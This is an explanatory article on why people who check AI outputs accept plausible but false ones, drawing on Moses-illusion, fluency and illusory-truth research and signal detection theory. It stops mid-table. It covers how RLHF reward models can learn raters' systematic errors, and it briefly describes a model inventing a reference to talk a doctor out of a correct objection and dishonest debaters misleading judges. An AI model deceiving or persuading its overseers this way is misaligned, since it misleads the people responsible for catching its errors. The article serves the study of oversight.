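# Why people who check AI outputs accept plausible but false ones, and what warnings and expertise change

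## What counts as accepting a plausible but false output?

Most people who read the question "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" answer "two", although they know it was Noah in the biblical story. Erickson and Mattson published experiments with this question in 1981, and psychologists call the lapse the Moses illusion. It is an example of a semantic illusion, in which people fail to notice a wrong word that is close in meaning to the right one.

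People who check the answers of AI systems can make the same mistake. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, write fluent text, some of which is false. In May 2024 Google researchers published *Advancing Multimodal Medical Capabilities of Gemini*, which includes a report that a medical version of the company's Gemini model wrote from a CT scan of a head. The report lists an "old left basilar ganglia infarct" among ordinary findings. An infarct is tissue that has died from lack of blood, and the basal ganglia are structures deep in the brain that help to control movement. There are no "basilar" ganglia, but there is a basilar artery at the base of the brain. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1164*, the term also appeared in a Google blog post, the press reported it only in August 2025, and Google reportedly corrected the post without comment before calling the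 error a typo. According to Futurism's *Heads, Shoulders, Knees, and Basilar Ganglia*, a neurologist, Bryan Moore, had pointed out the error to a reporter.

A plausible but false output is an AI answer that fits the question and its context but is untrue or contains an untrue claim. Many researchers would call this a hallucination, though they use the word loosely. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) propose limiting the word to confident errors and excluding answers that express uncertainty. They point out that nearly everything current models write reads well, so fluency doesn't distinguish hallucinations from other output, whereas a confident wrong answer gives the reader no cue to check it.

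A rater is a person who judges AI outputs for training, for evaluation or before someone uses them. A rater accepts a false output by marking it correct or, when comparing two answers, by choosing it over a true one. Acceptance here means a recorded judgement, so a rater can accept a claim without believing it.

### Four reasons for accepting a false output

The fact that "basilar ganglia" went uncorrected for so long does not show why readers overlooked it. A reader with no medical training may never have learnt the right name. A knowledge check tests for this missing knowledge by separately asking a direct question, such as "What is the name of the structures deep in the brain that help to control movement?" A rater who cannot answer had no correct name in memory to compare with the output.

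A neurologist reading quickly could also miss the word, and would pass the knowledge check a minute later. Psychologists use the term "knowledge neglect" for failing to use relevant knowledge that is in memory. Vanderbilt University's *Fact or fake* (2020) describes a study in which Duke undergraduates failed to notice the error in 41 percent of distorted questions, in which a wrong term had replaced a correct one. The researchers counted only students who could later supply the right name. Otherwise, they couldn't have told how many of the missed errors came from neglect and how many from ignorance. *Memory and the Moses illusion* (Bottoms, Eslick and Marsh, 2010) also describes people who overlook errors and afterwards show that they knew the correct information.

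Persuasion differs in that the rater starts out right and an argument changes their mind. Suppose a doctor questions the term "basilar", the model replies with an invented reference that some textbooks prefer it, and the doctor gives way. Research on debate, a method in which AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, provides evidence that arguments can mislead the judge. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, part of the research agenda of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI), describes earlier OpenAI studies in which people played the debaters. Dishonest debaters could win with ambiguous language or with arguments whose flaws were hard to find. To identify persuasion, an experimenter has to record the rater's judgement before and after the argument. A control group should judge twice without hearing any argument, since some people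 change their answers anyway.

The last possibility is that the rater notices the error and lets it pass. A radiologist might read "basilar", take it for a typo, and approve the report because the meaning is clear. Early critics of the Moses experiments similarly suspected that people notice the wrong name but politely answer the question the speaker must have meant. *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions* (Song and Schwarz, 2008) explains why this cannot fully account for the illusion. If people corrected the name silently, telling them to report such errors should eliminate the illusion, but in earlier experiments it did not. Song and Schwarz told their own participants to write "can't say" beside any question that had no correct answer if taken literally, and gave them a worked example, but 23 of 32 still wrote "two".

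That procedure addresses politeness but not ignorance, because Song and Schwarz did not separately check what participants knew. The missing check matters more for some questions than for others. When Song and Schwarz asked a different group what swallowed Joshua (the right name is Jonah), 20 of 60 people answered "don't know".

Raters may notice an error and still let it pass, whether out of politeness, because the form has no place to report it, or because a supervisor counts completed tasks. Better error detection would not help in these cases. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, list failing to detect a wrong output and failing to intervene effectively as separate ways in which human oversight goes wrong.

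An experimenter who gives the knowledge check twice, and also tells raters to mark any error they see, should find a different pattern for each reason:

| Why the rater accepted the output | Knowledge check before reading | Knowledge check after reading | Marks the error when told to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | wrong | wrong | no |
| Knowledge neglect | right | right | mostly no |
| Persuasion | right | wrong | no |
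| Letting it pass | right | right | yes |

In practice the pattern is less clear. Checking a rater's knowledge just before reading reminds them of the fact in question. If the check comes afterwards, the false output may already have altered what they remember; Bottoms and colleagues link overlooked errors to later harm to memory. A rater who knew the fact before reading but not afterwards may therefore have seen only the false statement, with no argument for it. Instructions to mark errors also act as a warning, so some raters will catch errors they would otherwise have missed, and the count of people who "let it pass" will be too high.

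One failed check is also weak evidence of ignorance. Kim and colleagues sort a language model's confident errors by repeating the question in other words and under other settings. If any version produces the right answer, they count the model as having had access to the knowledge. They call such an error in the model's answer a "semantic illusion", though in psychology the term refers to a reader's failure to detect an error. More rephrasings can only move errors out of the "no access" group, so its size is an upper bound on the number of errors where the model lacked the knowledge. In their data, the labels settled after about ten paraphrases. A researcher who asks raters only one question should likewise treat the share who fail as an upper bound on the share who lack the knowledge, although lucky guesses bias the estimate in the other direction.

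### What happens to a rater's judgement

Raters' work ranges from scoring chatbot answers for a contractor to checking a single medical report before a doctor acts on it. Some rate accuracy, relevance or style on scales, others choose between two answers, and others correct the text. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), people evaluated several models' answers over three rounds, using rating scales and later checklists. They often confused correctness with relevance and consistency, and as the tasks grew denser, they relied more on surface features and accepted well-formed wrong answers. Raters also don't always choose what they judge. In late 2024, Google allegedly told contract workers who evaluated Gemini to stop skipping prompts outside their expertise, according to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, which cites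 a TechCrunch report. Earlier guidelines had told them to skip a task if they lacked critical expertise, for example in coding or mathematics. Under a rule like the new one, raters routinely judge answers they lack the knowledge to check.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model towards outputs that people approve of. Raters usually see two answers to the same prompt and pick the one they think is better. Training needs far more judgements than people can supply, so developers first use the raters' choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to score outputs in their place. A common way to fit it gives each answer a score r and sets the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B at 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Equal scores mean even odds, and a one-point lead means that about 73% of raters would choose the higher-scoring answer. Developers then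 adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher scores. Where there is no automatic check, such as running code against tests, this process can reward truth only as far as raters can recognise it. Careless mistakes that affect true and false answers equally make the scores noisier without favouring either. But if most raters accept the same kind of falsehood, the reward model learns to score that kind of answer highly.

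This is why AISI's agenda treats systematic error separately from noise. It lists limited attention, cognitive biases, faulty reasoning, moral blind spots and each person's peculiar assumptions as possible sources. It is concerned with cases where a model knows more about a task than the people judging its text, code or actions, and where the quality of these outputs is knowable in principle, even if nobody can see it at once. People express preferences about the outputs, and developers use those preferences to align the model, that is, to make it behave as intended. AISI's example is code written for judges who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run. A rater in that position may prefer an answer that looks right to one that is correct, and developers will then train the model on that preference. The wider problem of how to reward good behaviour that people cannot efficiently judge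 is called scalable oversight.

AISI's last condition does not match the psychology experiments. Moses illusion researchers count only people who know the answer, while AISI assumes that raters know less than the model about the task as a whole. The two overlap when an expert-looking output contains a claim that the rater could have refuted from memory, such as a misnamed brain structure in a report for a neurologist. Findings on knowledge neglect may apply fairly directly to these claims. They do much less to explain why raters accept claims they could never have refuted, for which missing knowledge and persuasion are more likely explanations.

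### Measuring how well a rater discriminates

A rater can make two kinds of mistake, and a single accuracy figure doesn't show how often each occurs. The false-acceptance rate, which some papers call the false positive rate, is the share of false outputs that the rater accepts. The false-rejection rate is the share of true outputs that the rater rejects. Neither rate means much without the other, because a rater who rejects everything has a false-acceptance rate of zero but also rejects every true output.

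Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception under uncertainty, combines the two. Suppose that each output arouses some degree of suspicion, that false outputs arouse more on average, and that suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for both kinds. The distance between the centres of the curves is the rater's sensitivity, written d′: how well the rater tells false outputs from true ones. The criterion is the amount of suspicion the rater needs before rejecting an output. A rater can lower it at will, and doing so leaves the curves where they are. The formula for sensitivity is

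d′ = z(share of false outputs rejected) − z(share of true outputs rejected)

where z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, in standard deviations from its centre. Half of the curve lies below its centre, so z(50%) is 0, and z(10%) is about −1.28. At a d′ of zero the rater rejects true and false outputs equally often.

In a hypothetical example, a rater judges 100 outputs, 20 of which are false. The rater then receives a warning that some outputs contain errors and judges another 100, again with 20 false.

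| | Before the warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
| False outputs rejected, of 20 | 10 (50%) | 14 (70%) |
| False outputs accepted | 10 | 6 |
| True outputs rejected, of 80 | 8 (10%) | 18 (22.5%) |
| Outputs judged correctly, of 100 | 82 | 76 |
| Sensitivity, d′ | about 1.28 | about 1.28 |

Before the warning, d′ is 0 − (−1.28), or 1.28. Afterwards it is 0.52 − (−0.76), again about 1.28, so the rater discriminates no better than before. Only the criterion has changed. The rater used to reject an output only if it seemed more suspicious than 90% of true ones, and now rejects it if it seems more suspicious than 77.5% of them. This reduces accepted falsehoods from 10 to 6, so a study that reported only the false-acceptance rate would show a drop from 50% to 30%. If the warning had instead made the rater better at telling false outputs from true ones, so that rejections of false outputs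 rose to 70% while rejections of true ones stayed at 10%, d′ would have risen to about 1.81, with 86 outputs judged correctly.

A lower criterion can still be worthwhile. The invented warning prevents four false acceptances but causes ten extra false rejections, which is a net benefit if accepting a falsehood does more than two and a half times the harm of rejecting a truth. That may well be the case in a hospital. The same change in the rater can raise or lower accuracy, depending on the share of outputs that are false, which the rater does not control and often does not know. If half of the 100 outputs were false and the rater kept the same rejection rates, the number judged correctly would rise after the warning, from 70 to about 74.

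Experiments are needed to determine whether an intervention, such as a warning, shifts only the criterion in practice. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) notes that in human experiments, changing the payoffs shifts the criterion but does not change the observer's sensory capacity. Its hypothesis was that temperature, the setting that controls how random a language model's word choices are, would likewise shift only the criterion, but the results showed that temperature also changed sensitivity.

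The reason a rater accepts a false output affects which of the two quantities an intervention can change. A rater who lacks the relevant knowledge has a d′ near zero on those claims, so a warning can only make them reject more outputs, true and false alike. In knowledge neglect, the rater has the knowledge but doesn't use it, so sensitivity can improve. Persuasion can push d′ below zero, meaning that the rater rejects true outputs more often than false ones. A rater who notices errors but lets them pass may discriminate well in private even though the recorded judgements give a low d′. The remedy in that case is to change what the rater has to report.

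## Why do people miss errors that contradict what they know?

Psychologists have studied knowledge neglect mainly with trivia questions that contain one wrong word. Most of the explanations they debate start from three experiments by Erickson and Mattson (1981).

### The 1981 experiments

Erickson and Mattson told people that some questions might be distorted and impossible to answer, although only four were. They first showed the questions on a screen, one every five seconds. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020) reports that people gave the illusory answer, such as "two" for the Moses question, 52.3% of the time even though they had the relevant knowledge.

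The second experiment tested whether a question draws attention to the answer and away from the name. Participants judged statements as true or false, and the wrong name came first, as in "Moses took two animals of each kind on the Ark." The illusion rate fell to 26.5%. As Büttner (2002) notes in the doctoral thesis *Moses and the Ark*, participants now also worked through a printed booklet and judged statements instead of answering questions. In Büttner's own experiments, questions produced more illusions than statements about the same facts, while moving the wrong word within a statement made no significant difference. So at least part of the 1981 drop probably came from the change of task.

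In their third experiment, Erickson and Mattson varied the wrong name, using Moses, Adam, Abraham and Nixon. The closer the name was in meaning to Noah, the more people fell for it, and with Nixon the illusion disappeared. Later summaries disagree about how strong the illusion was with other names. Speckmann and Unkelbach give 52.3%, but this may be a mistake because it is exactly the figure from the first experiment. Büttner gives 35.8% for the standard wrong names, 33.2% for names chosen for similar meaning and 13.5% for names chosen for similar sound. That last average comes from four questions with rates of 0%, 0%, 1% and 53%, so the evidence that similar sound alone can cause the illusion came from a single question.

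A blog post, *The illusion of Moses* (2021), credits Erickson and Mattson with finding that about 80% of people missed the error. *A Dictionary of Psychology*, in an entry reprinted as The Yocum Library's *Fact of the Day* (2011), puts the share at roughly 50%. Büttner's table has no result near 80% for any of the 1981 experiments, so 80% can't be the rate for the experiment as a whole. But since 52.3% is an average over four questions, 80% could be the rate for one of them, most obviously the Moses question, if the other three averaged about 43%.

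### Partial matching

The illusion fails with Nixon, which suggests that people compare the name with something in memory, but only loosely. Reder and Kusbit (1991) and other psychologists call this partial matching. The words "animals", "each kind" and "Ark" bring back the story of the flood, including Noah. The reader compares the sentence with that memory by meaning, not word by word. If the two overlap enough, the reader answers "two" from memory. Only a poor match makes the reader stop and inspect the sentence. According to *Moses illusions, fast and slow* (Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys, 2025), Park and Reder described this in 2004 as a quick pass that flags a possible mismatch and a careful pass that may confirm it.

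To see why the names differ, suppose that a reader's memory of Noah consists of five features, and that a wrong name gets one point for each feature it shares.

| Feature of Noah | Moses | Adam | Nixon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Old Testament figure | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Received commands from God | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Leader | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Built the Ark | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 4 | 3 | 2 |

A reader who requires four points accepts Moses but rejects Adam, while a reader who requires only three accepts both. Both readers reject Nixon. In signal detection terms, the required score acts as the criterion, and the overlap between the names limits sensitivity.

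Such a loose check is useful because speakers often mispronounce words and mix up names, and listeners who insisted on an exact match would keep interrupting over harmless slips. Reder and Cleeremans (1990) proposed that a simple neural network could do the matching. After training on pairs of inputs and outputs, such a network still gives its usual output when part of the input is missing or slightly wrong.

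Several experiments varied the degree of overlap directly. Van Oostendorp and de Mul (1990) found illusions in 29% of cases with closely related names and 16% with loosely related ones, according to Büttner. Van Oostendorp and Kok (1990) strengthened the link artificially by having participants first memorise arbitrary word pairs, each joining a word from a later test sentence to the wrong name. This raised the illusion rate from 17% to 32% for loosely related names and from 30% to 44% for closely related ones. Memorising the pairs taught participants nothing about the facts being tested, such as who sailed the Ark, so the rise is hard to explain except by a better match between the wrong name and the sentence.

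When a question contains a wrong word, a close substitute such as "Moses" for "Noah" is harder to detect than a loosely related one such as "Adam", but it makes the question easier to answer. Van Jaarsveld, Dijkstra and Hermans (1997) asked people in one task only to detect distortions, and in another only to answer the question and ignore them. In the detection task, people judged 58.6% of the questions correctly when the wrong word was loosely related and 38.8% when it was close. In the answering task, accuracy was about the same for both, but people took longer when the word was loosely related.

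Researchers mostly pick the wrong words by intuition, so partial matching risks being a circular explanation. It explains nothing if the only sign that two words are close enough is that people confuse them. Raposo and Marques (2013), in *The contribution of fronto-parietal regions to sentence comprehension*, avoided this by having 20 people rate beforehand how closely each wrong word was related to the right one. Another 17 people then judged the sentences in a brain scanner, with 4.5 seconds for each. They were right about only 38% of the sentences with closely related errors, such as one in which the stepmother tries to kill Cinderella, instead of Snow White, with a poisoned apple. They were right about 77% of the plainly false sentences, whose wrong words had been rated as less closely related. Even when the analysis included only facts that people could supply in a later questionnaire,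 they had missed 60% of the closely related errors.

### Other explanations and their tests

People can miss an error even when they have taken in the wrong word. Many of those who fall for the illusion say they didn't see the word, but when Erickson and Mattson had people read the questions aloud, they still answered "two" after saying "Moses". Reder and Kusbit presented questions one word at a time and found that people spent no less time on the wrong word when they missed the distortion than when they caught it. In *The Moses, Mega-Moses, and Armstrong Illusions*, Shafto and MacKay (2000) asked what famous line Louis Armstrong said when he first set foot on the moon. People usually accepted such questions although they knew that Louis Armstrong was a jazz musician, and the experiment ruled out the possibility that they had misperceived the name.

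People may also miss an error because they know the right word but don't recall it. To test this, Reder and Kusbit had people study the true facts shortly before the questions. For example, someone might read that Clark Kent changes into Superman in a phone booth, and later get a question with "toll booth" instead. Studying made people faster and more accurate overall, but it lowered the illusion rate only from 35% to 31%. In a similar experiment by Reder and Cleeremans, the rate fell from 40% to 34%, and Büttner attributes most of the gain in correct responses to fewer "don't know" answers. People can evidently miss an error in a fact even when they have just read the correct version.

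Politeness towards the questioner cannot fully explain the illusion, as Song and Schwarz argued. Reder and Kusbit tested the politeness explanation in another way. Under "literal" instructions, people had to say "can't say" to any distorted question. Under "gist" instructions, they had to overlook small errors and answer what the question meant. If people normally notice the wrong name and tactfully ignore it, the gist task should be no easier than the literal one, because they must notice the error and then set it aside. But the gist task was faster and easier. In one experiment, people responded correctly 76% of the time under gist instructions and 57% under literal ones.

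Speckmann and Unkelbach object that this argument assumes people remember and follow their instructions throughout, whereas the gist task may be easier simply because it matches how people already listen when they expect cooperation. Their own evidence against the politeness explanation is that the illusion persisted in a paid multiple-choice test that always displayed an option to reject the question.

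Grammar has a clearer effect. Listeners tend to examine what a sentence emphasises and take the rest for granted. In French, Brédart and Modolo (1988) compared sentences like "It was Moses who took two animals of each kind on the Ark" with sentences like "It was two animals of each kind that Moses took on the Ark". People accepted 9.2% of the false statements when the sentence emphasised the wrong name and 34.1% when it emphasised another part. The two constructions also differ in how hard they are to parse, so Brédart and Docquier (1989) kept the sentence the same and underlined and capitalised one item. People then accepted 13.5% of the false statements when the wrong name was marked and 31.7% when another word was marked.

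Typographical emphasis might just make people suspicious, however. Kamas, Reder and Ayers (1996) had people study the true facts beforehand, sometimes with the critical name in capitals. These people later rejected more distorted questions, but also more sound ones, which suggests a shift in their criterion for rejecting a question. When the capitals were in the question itself, people in one experiment did get better at telling distorted questions from sound ones, but their criterion changed too. Emphasis therefore seems to help people tell the two apart somewhat, though less than the raw illusion rates suggest.

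Focus also can't fully explain why people miss errors. Raposo and Marques put the error in the background part of every false sentence, and people still caught 77% of the plainly false ones. People miss an error in the background more easily, but mostly when it also fits the rest of the sentence.

Partial matching can fit within "good enough" processing, a general theory of how people understand language. Beucler and colleagues describe two processes that run side by side, a fast one that uses rules of thumb and a more thorough analysis of the sentence. The fast process often finishes first, and its result can be wrong. Partial matching could be one of its rules of thumb. Readers also seem able to adjust how thorough they are. When van Jaarsveld and colleagues stressed accuracy alone, the illusion rate was 18.3%, compared with 32.9% when they stressed both accuracy and speed, though people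 who aimed for accuracy also rejected more sound questions. Song and Schwarz found a similar trade-off when they made the print hard to read.

Any missed error can be called an example of "good enough" processing after the fact. The idea is more informative when it includes a claim about effort, for instance that catching the error takes mental work. Some evidence supports this claim. Beucler and colleagues cite experiments in which people fell for the illusion more often while doing a second task, and a study in which people with more working memory, the capacity to hold and use information for a short time, detected more distortions. Neither finding shows that everyone who catches the error needs effort to do so.

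### Fast answers and considered ones

Psychologists often divide thinking into fast, effortless intuition and slow, effortful deliberation. On the usual version of this account, people's intuitive answer is "two", and they avoid the illusion only by stopping to think. The account also holds that those who don't stop notice nothing wrong. Beucler and colleagues tested both claims by asking people to answer each question twice.

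The first experiment had 100 American participants, who each saw 20 multiple-choice questions, half of them distorted. They had five seconds to give a first answer while remembering the positions of four crosses in a grid. The deadline and the memory task were meant to leave as little room as possible for deliberation. Participants then rated their confidence from 0 to 100% and answered the question again, with no deadline and nothing to memorise. The second experiment, with another 100 people, cut the time to four seconds and made the pattern harder to remember.

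In the third, 200 people answered some questions quickly and others at their own pace. Half of them saw wrong words similar to the right one, such as Moses, and the other half saw less similar ones, such as Goliath. Another 25 people had rated how similar each version was to the original question, from 0 to 100. The more similar versions averaged 38.7 and the less similar ones 23.2.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3, close words | Experiment 3, looser words |
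|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted questions: correct when fast | 20.4% | 13.3% | 13.5% | 28.9% |
| Distorted questions: correct when considered | 35.9% | 34.4% | 30.1% | 47.2% |
| Confidence in fast wrong answers to distorted questions | 72.1% | 70.7% | 74.3% | 73.4% |
| Confidence in fast correct answers to sound questions | 90.3% | 87.0% | 89.2% | 88.8% |

In the fast condition, people answered 86% to 89% of the undistorted questions correctly, and when they erred on a distorted question they mostly chose the illusory answer, so they were not guessing under pressure.

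Deliberation helped, but some participants avoided the illusion without it. Among participants who gave at least one correct final answer to a distorted question, an average of 46.1% of those answers had already been correct at the first attempt. This fell to 28.1% under the tighter limits of the second experiment. Some of the fast correct answers in the first experiment may therefore have involved a little deliberation, although the heavier memory load in the second could also have disrupted intuition. Even 28.1% is too high if only deliberation can produce the correct answer.

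Thinking longer also did not correct most of the people who had been fooled. In both of the two-answer experiments, about 63% to 64% of the responses to distorted questions were wrong at first and still wrong after unlimited time. People do not seem to have kept their wrong answers just to appear consistent, because a separate group of 50 people who answered only once, without a deadline, did about as well. They were right on 63.9% of all questions, sound and distorted together, compared with 64.9% for the main group's final answers.

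The confidence ratings are some evidence against the other claim, that people who fall for the illusion notice nothing. On average, people were 15 to 18 percentage points less confident in their wrong answers than in correct answers to sound questions, which suggests that something in the question bothered at least some of them within seconds. But most of this doubt came from people who then changed their answer. Those who stayed wrong were only slightly less confident than people who answered sound questions correctly, and in the first experiment the difference was no longer statistically significant once Beucler and colleagues excluded "don't know" answers.

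Missing knowledge could also explain a little of the doubt. Beucler and colleagues did not check what each person knew, but relied on the high accuracy for sound versions and on using questions that people in an earlier study had mostly been able to answer. A person who wasn't sure who built the Ark might answer "two" with low confidence without sensing any error.

Beucler and colleagues conclude that intuition produces two competing responses, the answer "two" and a sense that the name should be Noah. The stronger response becomes the person's first answer, and the closer the two are in strength, the more the person doubts that answer. This fits the finding that people were more accurate when the wrong word was more loosely related to the right one, which should strengthen the sense that something is off. The claim about doubt has weaker support, because confidence in wrong answers was practically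 the same for close and looser words in the third experiment, and comparisons between easier and harder questions gave mixed results.

In the revised account, deliberation still helps, since considered answers were better in every experiment, but it plays a smaller role. People can catch the error by intuition and can still miss it after deliberating. Researchers who use semantic illusions to measure how reflective people are will therefore count some people as reflective when their intuition was simply right.

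### From trivia questions to long AI answers

People probably also miss errors in AI outputs when the wrong term is similar to the right one. Language models learn to produce words that fit their context, so when a model gets a term wrong, the wrong term will often be of this kind. "Basilar ganglia" is similar to the correct term in both sound and meaning, a combination that Shafto and MacKay found especially likely to mislead people. Büttner reports that in one of their experiments, people responded correctly to 70% of questions when the wrong name was similar only in meaning, but to 51% when it was also similar in sound. Büttner also notes that Shafto and MacKay did not check what participants knew.

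An error's position in the sentence should also matter. Baker and Wagner (1987) asked people to read short expository paragraphs and underline anything false. One error replaced "leeches" with "rats" in a claim about how physicians in the past let blood. Readers caught 80% of errors in main clauses and 69% in subordinate clauses. A false detail in an AI answer may get past more readers if it appears in an aside, as in "the drug, first approved in 1987, lowers blood pressure", than if it appears in a main clause.

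Baker and Wagner's experiment is the closest of these early ones to what a rater does, and its readers did much better than people who answer Moses questions. One reason may be that they only had to look for errors. Kamas and colleagues found that people responded correctly to 62% of questions when they only had to watch for distortions and to 40% when they also had to answer. A rater told to check facts is closer to the first situation, while a doctor who reads an AI report to decide on treatment is closer to the second. Error rates from dedicated raters may therefore underestimate how often people miss errors when they check answers while using them.

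Surrounding text can make an error harder to notice, even when spotting it takes no special knowledge. Barton and Sanford (1993) asked people where the survivors of an air crash should be buried. Many people suggested a place, although survivors are alive and don't need burying. When Barton and Sanford added information relevant to choosing a burial place, the share who noticed the problem fell from 76% to 49%. In one version of the question, 80% noticed the problem when the accident was a bicycle crash but only 26% when it was a plane crash, presumably because people expect deaths in a plane crash. A long answer can surround a false claim with a lot of relevant, accurate context, which may make the claim harder to notice.

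The illusion rates from these experiments don't transfer to the checking of AI outputs. Experimenters choose facts that nearly everyone knows, change one word in a single sentence and often distort half of the questions. Büttner had people rate illusion sentences and sentences from real written sources, and the two kinds differed significantly in several respects. People who check AI outputs also know much more about some claims, and much less about others, than the average participant knows about Noah. Speckmann and Unkelbach list expertise among the factors that weaken the illusion.

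A longer answer can contain more errors, which also changes the effect of a given miss rate. Suppose a rater misses 30% of errors, each independently of the others, and an answer contains three. The rater misses all three, and so accepts the answer, only 2.7% of the time, but finds all three only 34% of the time. Whether a 30% miss rate is tolerable therefore depends on whether the rater has to reject bad answers or repair them. Real misses will not be independent, because a tired rater may miss all three errors, so the chance of accepting the answer is higher than 2.7%.

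Nor can partial matching explain why raters accept an invented reference, or an argument that goes wrong although every sentence in it is true.

The finding about doubt may still be useful, since developers could ask raters to mark the passages they feel least sure of and send those for a second check. But Beucler and colleagues compared sound and distorted versions of familiar questions. In a long answer, raters will also feel less sure about true claims on unfamiliar subjects, so their marks would reflect gaps in their knowledge as well as errors in the text. Raters would also leave many errors unmarked if, like most people who stayed wrong in the experiments, they felt almost as sure as if the question had been sound.

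## What makes a false statement feel true?

Partial matching explains how a wrong word gets past a reader who has the right one in memory. But when readers know little about a claim, they often judge it by how easy it is to take in, which psychologists call processing fluency. In *Metacognitive experiences as information*, Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues (2020) list several things that affect fluency but have no bearing on whether a claim is true, including the contrast between text and background, the legibility of handwriting or print, and the familiarity of a speaker's accent.

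Ease of processing is a reasonable cue to truth in everyday life. Familiar material is easier to process than new material, and if a claim seems familiar, other people have probably made it and may believe it. People go wrong when the ease comes from something other than familiarity. Song and Schwarz cite experiments in which people were more likely to judge statements such as "Osorno is a city in Chile" true when the print contrasted clearly with the background. People also accepted a saying more readily when it rhymed ("woes unite foes") than when it had the same meaning but didn't rhyme ("woes unite enemies").

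### Hard-to-read print and the Moses illusion

If questions seem familiar when they are easy to read, people might be more careful with questions that are hard to read. Song and Schwarz tested this by printing questions in either black Arial or the harder-to-read grey Brush Script. Each participant answered one undistorted question, about which country is famous for cuckoo clocks, banks and pocket knives, and one distorted question. The distorted question was about Moses in the first experiment, with 32 students, and about Joshua and the whale in the second, with 60.

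| | Easy print | Hard print |
|---|---|---|
| Moses question: fell for the illusion | 15 of 17 (88%) | 8 of 15 (53%) |
| Moses question: answered "can't say" | 1 of 17 (6%) | 6 of 15 (40%) |
| Sound question, first experiment: correct | 15 of 17 (88%) | 8 of 15 (53%) |
| Joshua question: fell for the illusion | 14 of 30 (47%) | 7 of 30 (23%) |
| Joshua question: answered "can't say" | 7 of 30 (23%) | 12 of 30 (40%) |
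| Sound question, second experiment: correct | 19 of 30 (63%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |

In the first experiment, hard-to-read print improved answers to the distorted question about as much as it worsened answers to the undistorted one. Nobody called the undistorted question distorted, but people who read it in Brush Script more often wrote "don't know" or named a country other than Switzerland. Song and Schwarz argue that extra attention alone would not have made these answers worse, so the print must have made people trust their first thought less, whether it was right or wrong. A simpler possibility is that some people had trouble reading the question, though that would not explain why more people noticed the error about Moses when the print was hard to read.

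Song and Schwarz's samples are small. They report p-values below 0.02 and 0.04 for the drop in illusions, but a Fisher exact test, which suits small counts better, gives about 0.05 for the first experiment and 0.10 for the second. There appears to be no peer-reviewed replication, and related findings have replicated poorly. Song and Schwarz cited a then unpublished study by Alter and colleagues, in which harder reading improved people's reasoning. According to FORRT's *Overcoming intuition*, an entry in a database of replications, Many Labs 2, a large international project, later tested whether a harder-to-read font helps people solve logic problems. The original effect was 0.64 standard deviations in favour of the harder font, and the replication found −0.03.

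A similar claim, that hard-to-read fonts help people solve maths problems with a tempting wrong answer, also failed. In *Disfluent fonts don't help people solve math problems* (2015), Meyer and colleagues pooled the original experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it and found no effect on the share of problems solved. Hard fonts slowed people down slightly without making them more analytical. These failures don't directly refute Song and Schwarz, because noticing a wrong name is a different task from solving a maths problem, but they do undermine the proposed mechanism, in which difficulty prompts careful thought. On this evidence, printing AI outputs in an awkward font would be a poor way to protect raters from accepting false ones, and even Song and Schwarz's study suggests that raters would do worse on sound outputs.

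### The illusory truth effect

Repetition also makes a statement easier to process, and there is much more evidence on it. People tend to judge a statement truer if they have seen or heard it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Hasher and colleagues first reported it in 1977, using plausible claims such as the false claim that the capybara is the largest marsupial. In a typical experiment, people first read a set of statements, often while rating how interesting they are. Later they judge the truth of those statements mixed with new ones.

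Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correcting for signs that small studies with weak results had gone unpublished, they estimated that repeating a statement raises its perceived truth by 0.37 standard deviations. The effect was about as large for false statements as for true ones. In signal detection terms, repetition therefore mostly loosens the criterion, meaning that people more readily accept whatever they have seen before.

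Each further repetition of a statement adds less to how true it seems. In the first of two experiments in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* (Hassan and Barber, 2021), people saw trivia statements up to nine times and rated their truth from 1 to 6 a week later. The 51 people in the final sample gave repeated statements an average of 4.49 and new ones 3.76. The second experiment went up to 27 showings. In both, ratings rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of showings, so the second encounter with a statement made the most difference. On such a curve, 27 earlier showings raise the rating less than five times as much as one does. All the statements were true, but they were mostly ones that people were unlikely to know, so participants would have been just as unsure about false ones.

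People also seem to underestimate how much repetition affects their judgements of truth, according to earlier work cited by Mattavelli, Bianchi and Motterlini (2025).

### Does knowing the answer protect people?

Fazio, Brashier and colleagues tested the decades-old assumption that repetition makes a claim seem truer only when people can't check it against memory, in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (2015). Half of their statements concerned facts that earlier participants had tended to know, and the other half concerned obscure ones. A false statement about a well-known fact might be that the leopard is the fastest land animal, when most people know it is the cheetah. Participants saw some of the statements in advance, then judged the truth of these and new ones. In a separate knowledge check, they chose between the true and false versions of each fact.

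Repetition made statements seem truer whether they concerned unknown facts or facts that the same person got right in the knowledge check. The latter effect is an example of knowledge neglect. Fazio and colleagues concluded that people sometimes rely on fluency without consulting what they know. They supported this conclusion by comparing two simple models of how a person reaches a judgement.

Both models use three probabilities. K is the chance that the reader retrieves the relevant knowledge, F the chance that the reader goes by fluency and says "true", and G the chance of guessing "true" when neither settles the matter. If fluency comes first, the reader consults memory only when the statement does not feel fluent enough to accept, and the chance of accepting a false statement is

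F + (1 − F)(1 − K)G

If knowledge comes first, fluency matters only when retrieval fails, and the chance is

(1 − K)[F + (1 − F)G]

Suppose that repetition raises F from 10% to 30% and that G is 50%. These invented values give the following rates of acceptance for a false statement:

| | New statement | Repeated statement | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak knowledge (K = 30%), fluency first | 41.5% | 54.5% | 13 points |
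| Weak knowledge (K = 30%), knowledge first | 38.5% | 45.5% | 7 points |
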